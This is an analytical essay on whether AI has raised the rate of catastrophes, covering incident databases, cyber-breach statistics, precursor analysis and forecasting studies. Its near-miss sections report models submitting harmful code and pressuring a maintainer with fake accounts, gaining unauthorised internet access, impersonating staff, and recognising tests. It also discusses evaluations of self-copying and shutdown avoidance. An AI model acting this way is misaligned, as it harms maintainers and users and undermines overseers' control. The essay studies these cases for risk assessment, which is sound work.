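In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgment than before, because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

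METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

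Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the policy, the company must compare its pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. With that baseline, METR's estimate of about two is right at the threshold. The April version used the pace that the company would expect now without significant help from AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The actual pace would then be only 1.6 times as fast, clearly below the threshold.

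Both versions also require only that automation could plausibly explain the doubling, which is easier to show than that it does. Under the July wording, someone who accepts METR's central estimate has good grounds for saying that Anthropic has met the threshold or is about to. Someone who gives more weight to the 1.4 figure for all developers, or to a jump combined with a smaller change in slope, can reasonably say that Anthropic hasn't met it.

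Outsiders can't resolve this with public models alone, because much of the evidence for a steeper slope came from unreleased ones. A regulator who wanted to use a trend break as a trigger would need companies to report scores for internal models and the dates their researchers began using those models.

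## Incident counts and near misses in the AI era

Incident records count the harms that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, unlike capability scores, which measure what the systems can do. Catastrophes are too rare for a count to reveal a change in their rate within a lifetime, but scams, crashes and data breaches happen every day. If small and large harms become more frequent together, a break in the rate of small harms would be an early warning of more large ones.

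### Two lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

Each incident counts as one entry, however much harm it did. Recent entries include a self-driving bus crash in Japan, in which the bus hit a stone wall and no one was hurt, and a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

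*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from 109 in Atherton's roundup for the previous three months. This rise would be statistically significant in a standard comparison of two Poisson counts (p = 0.015). But 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and then searched back through local news. Without those 15, the p-value is 0.12. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The roundup also groups entries by when they were processed rather than when the events happened, and one entry in this batch concerns an arrest in 2021.

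Late additions to an incident database can hide growth or exaggerate it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. Incidents from the latest year have had the least time to be added, so that year's total is probably too low compared with earlier ones.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger list. Its software groups news articles about the same event, drawing on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early December 2026 the list contained about 19,565 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm). It had grown by some 630 in three weeks, or nearly 30 a day, compared with about two a day for the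 AI Incident Database. The newest entry was a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT, which many people would not call an incident.

The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because a surge in articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower that share. A better denominator would be how much people use AI, but neither list includes a reliable measure of that.

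Changes in method can also create breaks in the data. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. If the project switched to a model that labeled more incidents as severe, severe incidents would suddenly appear to increase.

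### Software vulnerabilities

Cyber harm is better measured. Security researchers give each publicly known software flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and some countries require companies to report data breaches.

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. By the end of September, the count had already passed an industry forecast of 66,000 for the whole year, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

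Part of the rise comes from a rule change that lets more organizations issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, which tracks vulnerabilities. But this can't explain the increase that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found within a fixed group of 21 organizations. Those organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws by itself. VulnCheck attributes most of the year's increase to AI-assisted searching.

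The number of recorded flaws measures discoveries rather than harm. A flaw has usually existed for years before someone finds it, and finding it lets the developer fix it. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of harm. VulnCheck says the share of flaws exploited has stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from about 670 to 1,370. Google, which counts exploitation more narrowly, found a smaller rise. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67 percent increase in the monthly rate.

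### Japan's breach reports

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report breaches of personal data within days. The commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorized Access* (2026, in Japanese) gives these preliminary figures.

| 2026 | Reports of unauthorized access | Reports per day | Breaches affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
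| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

At the April to June rate, we would expect about 90 reports in 16 days, so October's count of 830 was about nine times the expected number. Even September's higher rate implies only 162. If reports were independent, a count of 830 would be practically impossible under the Poisson model.

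But the reports are not independent. A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect hundreds of its customers. The table below shows how the test changes if every attack produces the same number of reports.

| Reports per attack | Attacks expected in 16 days at September's rate | Attacks implied by 830 reports | Chance of at least that many |
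|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 830 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 16 | 83 | about 10⁻³¹ |
| 100 | 1.6 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 830 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |

The last row is extreme but plausible. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 attack on a single service that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, more than the total number of reports the commission received from April to mid-October. The commission's total alone therefore cannot show that attacks became more frequent.

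A separate survey by the MM Research Institute, described in the same article, counts breaches at the service providers themselves. There were fewer than ten a month until the summer and 52 in November, so attacks on providers did increase, at least fivefold.

Better reporting probably explains part of October's jump. ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026, in Japanese) lists a minister's public appeal on October 6, a meeting of ministries on October 8 and a warning to businesses on October 9, all within the 16 days. These may have prompted companies to check their systems and report what they found. But better reporting could explain the whole jump since September only if companies had previously reported fewer than one breach in five. Breaches affecting more than a million people are harder to overlook, and they rose even faster than small ones, to about 13 times their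 average rate from April to September.

The jump would have been much less visible in a broader count. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026) reports that breach reports from all causes fell from 21,007 to 19,417 that year. Only 1,256 of the fiscal 2025 reports to the commission concerned unauthorized access, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so even a large percentage change in that category could go unnoticed in the total.

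### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers very probably used AI to search for targets and break into them. But the office also traced several breaches to basic failures, such as badly configured websites and known software flaws that nobody had fixed, according to Umebayashi's *Government Warns Businesses after Repeated Data Leaks* (2026, in Japanese).

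These explanations are compatible, because a breach may require both a careless company and an attacker able to find it among thousands of others. Companies were presumably about as careless in April as in October, so carelessness alone can't explain the jump, but an easier way to search for careless companies could.

September's rate would have produced 162 reports, so the excess is 668, or 80 percent of the 830. If better reporting doubled the share of breaches that reached the commission, about 61 percent of the October reports would still reflect a real increase in breaches. AI could be responsible for all of that increase or only part of it, because criminals may also have shared a new method or copied each other's success. To find out, investigators would have to examine a random sample of breaches for signs of AI use and compare them with breaches from the spring.

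Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly reported in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Together with the Japanese data, this is fairly strong evidence of a break in the rate of ordinary cyberattacks, to which AI likely contributed. It is too early to know whether the new rate will last.

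### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also have few serious accidents to count. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how close each reported malfunction came to damaging a reactor's core.

Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, but the second one works and prevents damage to the core. An analyst asks what else would have had to go wrong for damage to occur. If the second generator had a 5 percent chance of failing, and the operators then had a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage was 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent.

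The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. For faults that last a while, such as a broken pump, it calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it was present. Adding up the results gives an estimate of the accident rate:

expected accidents per year = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*,

where the *p*'s are the conditional probabilities and *T* is the number of years covered. If the precursors in one year add up to 0.01, the estimate is one accident a century, a rate that would take centuries to check by counting accidents alone.

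The sum can depend heavily on one event. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 0.6 percent, which adds as much to the sum as 6,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold.

The failure probabilities are credible because engineers have tested pumps, valves and generators many thousands of times. Multiplying them is less reliable when one cause disables several safeguards together. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup power at once, so this method would have made the accident look far less likely than it was.

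### Near misses in AI

Two events in 2026 resemble precursors. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

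An analyst treating the July event as a precursor would list the further steps needed for it to become a disaster. The maintainer would have had to accept the code, other developers to miss it, many important systems to install it, and their operators to fail to contain the damage. If each step had a 1 to 10 percent chance, the combined probability was between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. Nobody has data comparable to the generator tests to narrow that range.

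Some of the probabilities can be measured, however. The institute replayed its scenario to see how often models attacked, which a nuclear regulator can't do with a real reactor. OpenAI says it can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If it tested the cutoff 1,000 times without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent under the conditions of the test.

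Those conditions may differ from real use. The July test ran with internet access on and the model's protections against hacking off, so the analyst also has to estimate how often anyone runs a model that way. Newer models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The reduction in attacks may therefore not carry over to situations they don't identify as tests.

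Adding up precursors also requires a fairly complete list of them. American nuclear plants must report malfunctions to the NRC, but the public learned of these two AI events because the organizations involved described them. In a similar event in late October, agents in a safety test run by Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff (AI Incident Database, number 1,828). More such reports could mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that evaluators are running more tests, or that organizations are becoming more open.

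Near misses also lead to changes that make earlier near misses less relevant. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training, so an estimate based on September's event reflects a setup that no longer exists. The NRC has the same difficulty when plants replace faulty parts, but reactors change slowly enough for several years of precursors to remain comparable, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

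### Do small and large harms share causes?

The main objection to using small harms as a warning is that large ones may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Measures that prevent cuts and falls, such as gloves and handrails, do not prevent explosions. In nuclear power, too, the typical accident cost less after 1980, while the worst accidents became more extreme.

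A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a share *s* of the risk of catastrophe comes from the same causes as small harms, and those causes become *r* times as frequent, the total risk is multiplied by

1 + *s*(*r* − 1).

If small harms rise fivefold, the risk of catastrophe also rises fivefold when *s* is 1, by 40 percent when *s* is 0.1, and not at all when *s* is zero. Japan's large data breaches rose along with its small ones, which suggests that breaches of different sizes have common causes. But data on breaches provide little evidence about events that kill people, let alone a large share of humanity.

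Supporters of precursor analysis can reply that the method counts events that are steps toward catastrophe, whether or not they cause harm. The NRC records a failed generator that hurt nobody because the failure is a step toward core damage, which a worker's broken wrist is not. By this standard, most entries in the AI Incident Database are irrelevant to catastrophe, while a model that deceives people or escapes its restrictions may matter even if it does no damage.

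This answers the Texas City example well, but it works only for routes to disaster that someone has thought of. Some researchers worry about an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Such a system would produce no near misses in ordinary use, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. Tests that tempt models to misbehave are meant to produce those near misses early, but they become less informative as models get better at recognizing tests.

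## Whether a break in capability means a break in catastrophe rates

AI progress sped up in 2024, and ordinary cyberattacks probably became more frequent in the fall of 2026. Neither change alone shows that catastrophes have become more likely, because safeguards may also have improved. To infer a catastrophe rate from capability, a forecaster has to estimate how often something could go badly wrong and how often people would stop it.

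### Attempts and safeguards

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

λ = *N* × *p* × *q*.

Here λ is the event rate, *N* is the number of attempts or opportunities in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and *q* is the share of attempts that safeguards let through. An attempt might be a terrorist's plot or an occasion when an AI system acts against its operators' instructions. The numbers below are invented.

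| | Attempts a year | Chance of success if not stopped | Share let through | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Ten times the attempts, better safeguards | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 |
| Ten times the attempts, same safeguards | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Ten times the attempts, each ten times as likely to succeed, better safeguards | 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |

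If the number of attempts rises tenfold and safeguards don't improve, the catastrophe rate also rises tenfold. The rate stays the same despite the extra attempts if safeguards cut the share they let through from 10 percent to 1 percent. If attempts grow by 50 percent a year, that share has to fall by a third every year to keep the rate constant. If it falls by only a fifth a year, the rate grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in about four years, even though safeguards are improving.

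A company that stops 99 percent of attacks may be stopping mainly the easy ones, in which case multiplying averages understates the risk. Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts are hopeless and safeguards stop all of them, while the other ten get through 10 percent of the time and have a 1 percent chance of success if they do. The average attempt then has a 1 percent chance of getting through and a 0.1 percent chance of success if not stopped, which suggests a rate of 100 × 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001. The true rate is 10 × 1% × 10%, or 0.01.

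### Putting numbers into the model

Anterola and colleagues, who proposed the fivefold threshold for AI progress, use a similar model for the misuse of AI. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scale the result by how widely a company releases its AI model. Public access counts as 1 and restricted access as less. A downloadable model can count as more than 1 because users can copy it and remove its protections. The calculation has to include the harm per success because a technology can make disasters larger without making them more frequent.

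The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and puts the added cost of public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview at about $68 billion. Keeping the added cost below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. The calculation leaves out defenders' own use of AI against these attacks. If AI helped defenders prevent half of those losses, the added cost would fall to about $43 billion.

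Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. The result is also a sum of many small losses, so it does not give the rate of catastrophe.

The chance of success is the easiest term to measure. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, no model released before 2026 completed all the steps. Two models released in April 2026 did, GPT-5.5 in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent, but the change from none is real. Outsiders have much poorer data on safeguards, such as how often identity checks fail or users get around monitoring, so a forecaster may know that *p* has risen but not how *q* has changed.

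For biological weapons, the model divides an attack into six stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each. AI advice helps most at stages where the obstacle is a lack of information. If people already get through a stage half the time, even perfect advice on that stage can at most double the overall chance of success. But a model that allows only one way through a stage will understate the danger if there are several.

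Anterola and colleagues give no values for the number of biological attempts or the harm from each success, and they call the available evidence "too thin" for a numerical threshold. So the formula shows what people would need to know about one of the most discussed routes to mass death, but it can't be checked against data.

### Aviation, computing and nuclear weapons

People on both sides of the dispute cite earlier technologies. Three of them developed very differently (the figures are rounded).

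| Technology | What grew | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation, 1970–2019 | Flights a year, about fourfold | Fatal accidents per million flights fell from about 6 to 0.5 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2024 | Transistors on a leading chip, from 2,300 to about 200 billion | No catastrophe |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945–1954 | Largest explosion from one bomb, from under 10 tons of TNT before 1945 to 15 million | No use in war since 1945, but one war could kill hundreds of millions |

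In aviation, the number of fatal accidents fell by about two-thirds even as opportunities for disaster multiplied. Investigators learned from crashes, and their lessons stayed useful because the same types of aircraft flew for decades. Almost nobody on board wanted the plane to crash, but on September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed planes deliberately, killing nearly 3,000 people by a method that airport security had not been designed to stop. The falling accident rate did not reflect the risk of such an attack.

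Chips improved nearly a hundred-million-fold without a catastrophe because more transistors did not, by themselves, give anyone a way to kill large numbers of people. In the formula, *p* stayed close to zero. This record is a good reason not to infer danger from growth in computing power alone, but a weaker reason for confidence about AI, because that growth now produces systems that can carry out attacks.

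Nuclear weapons increased the possible size of a disaster within months, and no count of past catastrophes could have revealed the change. Physicists knew of it because they understood the mechanism and had tested a bomb. By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war exclude only rates above about 3.7 percent a year. If the true rate were 1 percent a year, the chance of no nuclear war in 81 years would still be 44 percent. Nuclear safeguards also benefit from the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can make more.

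Technologies have stayed safe as they grew when failures were small, frequent and public, few people were trying to cause them, and the technology changed slowly enough for old lessons to apply. Self-driving cars meet most of these conditions. An AI agent with access to its developer's own computers meets few of them, since its failures may be rare and secret, and the developer replaces the model within months. Any single precedent for "AI" is therefore likely to mislead.

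### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for continuity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI may change the economy as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Narayanan's talk of the same name distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and getting those products adopted, and stresses the large gap between models and products. Models can therefore improve suddenly without causing an equally abrupt change in the world.

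Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. In terms of the formula, opportunities for disaster grow only as fast as institutions adopt AI, and safeguards have time to grow with them.

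This argument is persuasive about accidents in hospitals, power plants and other places where an institution decides when to use AI. It is much less persuasive about criminals, who need no approval to adopt a new tool, or AI developers, who use their strongest models before anyone else can. The jump in cyberattacks in 2026 took months rather than decades.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that if many failed predictions of radical change were enough to rule out the next one, no change could ever be bigger than those before it. This second argument correctly rejects past continuity as proof that no break will come, but continuity can still justify a low starting probability, which allows for a break.

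The two essays also disagree about human control. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites chess as a counterexample: a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone until about 2013, after which the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, but attribute it to the computer's speed and doubt that it applies to most other work. If they are wrong about supervising AI, human approval could still be required but stop very few attempts. Other AI systems might supervise instead, but people would then depend on safeguards they could not check themselves.

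### The case for a break

The strongest argument for a break is that AI systems can act on their own. Every deliberate attack in the historical record needed people who wanted it, which limited the number of attempts. If an AI system can form and carry out a harmful plan, the number of attempts depends on how many copies are running and how often they go wrong. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a situation that leads one of them to misbehave may lead thousands to do so at once. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would then greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster, as at Fukushima.

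The other main argument is that progress may outpace safeguards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Governments and companies that plan safeguards around forecasts that are too low will tend to finish them late. But developers can use better AI to build better safeguards, so faster progress could raise or lower *q*.

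Both arguments describe ways the rate could rise, but neither gives the new rate. Steinhardt had the same difficulty when he added ten percentage points for AI.

### Can any evidence count against "AI is different"?

Skeptics object that no evidence could count against the claim. If they cite a century of technologies that caused no catastrophe, proponents reply that none of those technologies was intelligent. If they point out that today's AI systems have killed few people, proponents reply that the danger will come from later ones. If they name a physical obstacle, proponents reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Each reply may be correct, but people who explain away all contrary evidence can't find out whether they are wrong.

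One reply is that a specific version of the claim can be tested, such as "AI will increase the number of serious attempts faster than safeguards reduce the share that gets through." If that is false, people could find out long before any catastrophe.

A second reply is that if an observation would raise someone's estimate, the rules of probability require them to lower it when the observation doesn't occur. Suppose a person gives a break a 10 percent chance. They also think a certain kind of AI escape has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030 and would raise their estimate of a break to 30 percent. If no such escape happens by then, their estimate must fall to 5 percent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

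A skeptic who would dismiss any AI disaster as an ordinary industrial accident also holds a view that no evidence could change. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against people on either side who won't name an observation or a date that would count against their view.

### What would have changed people's minds in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides to name such observations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks. They debated and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

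The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. The two groups also had similar expectations about capability. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed almost entirely about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe. Dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of such AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if it arrives, about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned.

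The participants also estimated how likely each observation was and what they would believe if it happened. The table gives each group's median.

| By 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
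| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 33% | 26% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |

A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have multiplied the median skeptic's odds of catastrophe by about ten and left the median concerned participant's unchanged. Some concerned participants would have taken it as a sign that powerful AI was closer, and others as a sign that evaluators were catching problems in time. Whether evaluators would find this ability was still the best question for reducing disagreement. For a typical pair, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, mostly because concerned participants would lower their estimates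 slightly if evaluators found nothing.

Evidence could have moved the concerned group, whose estimate would have fallen from 25 to 2 percent given an accepted solution to alignment. However, the group would have chosen the experts who judged that solution. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, which leaves open what evidence would persuade those people.

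The individual figures are rough, because each side had 11 people and they spent about ten minutes on most questions. In a quicker version, the concerned participants said the two disasters would raise their estimate to 37 percent, but in the longer version they said the disasters would lower it to 17 percent.

The skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve one of the famous mathematical problems than the concerned group did, but neither group expected a solution to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much.

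The question about forecasting is close to settled. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions in July 2026, but the question is about a contest in 2030. The near misses of 2026 do not settle the question about copying and shutdown, because a model that gains limited internet access has not shown all three abilities required. Most of the other questions run until 2030.

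### Newer forecasts and the old rate

The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Each model also forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast typically raised a model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

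AI models may not be good at conditional forecasts like these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasts, but lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges. Even so, the models' answers, like those of the human participants in 2023, suggest that faster progress alone is weak evidence of catastrophe.

Human experts on the institute's panel gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe of this size by 2050, and 4.2 percent for one from any cause. Steinhardt's old rate of 0.002 a year implies about 4.8 percent over the same period. The experts attributed nearly half of the risk to AI, yet their total was no higher than the historical rate implies. They may think that famine, war and disease have become less deadly, or they may not have started from a historical rate. The AI models' median for any cause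 was 8.5 percent, which implies a rate almost twice Steinhardt's.

### Evidence named in advance

A forecaster can avoid the charge that a claimed break is irrefutable by writing down in advance how each possible result would count for or against it. In the table, a break means that AI has raised the rate of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity from 0.002 a year, which is Steinhardt's figure, to 0.02 a year. Each ratio is the probability of the result with a break divided by its probability without one, so ratios below 1 support the old rate.

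| Observation, 2027–2031 | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 9.6 | 0.91 | Whether AI caused it |
| AI causes a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people within days | 5 | 0.79 | Whether far larger disasters have the same causes |
| Serious attempts rise tenfold and the share that gets past safeguards does not fall | 4 | 0.67 | Whether the most dangerous attempts get through as often as the rest |
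| Outside evaluators find that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 3 | 0.65 | Whether it would do so unprompted |
| Capability grows much faster than forecasters expected | 1.4 | 0.87 | Whether safeguards kept up |
| Reported AI incidents double | 1.1 | 0.89 | Whether AI became more dangerous or people used and reported it more |
| The share that gets past safeguards falls at least as fast as attempts rise | 0.33 | 1.5 | Whether the safeguards would hold against more capable systems |
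| A method of controlling AI withstands outsiders' attacks through several generations of models | 0.33 | 1.3 | Whether every developer uses it |

Only the ratios for a catastrophe follow from the two rates. The 1.4 for capability is taken from the AI models' factor, and the 3 for copying and shutdown is a compromise between the ratios of about 10 for the skeptics of 2023 and about 1 for the concerned. The others compare guessed probabilities. For example, the 4 comes from assuming a 40 percent chance that safeguards would fail to keep up in this way if there has been a break, and a 10 percent chance if there has not. Anyone who disagrees can substitute their own pair of numbers, but should do so before 2027.

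On these figures, a break in capability is poor evidence of a break in the catastrophe rate. Someone who starts with a 10 percent probability of a break in the rate would need six or seven independent surprises about capability to reach 50 percent. They would reach 57 percent if safeguards failed to keep up with a tenfold rise in attempts and evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and their estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.38 percent to about 1.2 percent. If safeguards instead kept pace, a method of control held up and five years passed without a catastrophe, the probability of a break would fall to about 1 percent and the estimated yearly risk to 0.22 percent, close to the old rate.

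These calculations multiply the ratios as though the observations were independent, which exaggerates how far the estimate moves in either direction. A model that can evade shutdown is probably also better at getting past other safeguards, so the second finding would add less than the first. The most useful figures in the table are also the hardest to obtain. AI companies know roughly how many serious attempts they detect and how many of those they stop, but their records omit the attempts that go unnoticed. To estimate the share it misses, a company would have to let outsiders stage attacks without warning and count how many it catches.
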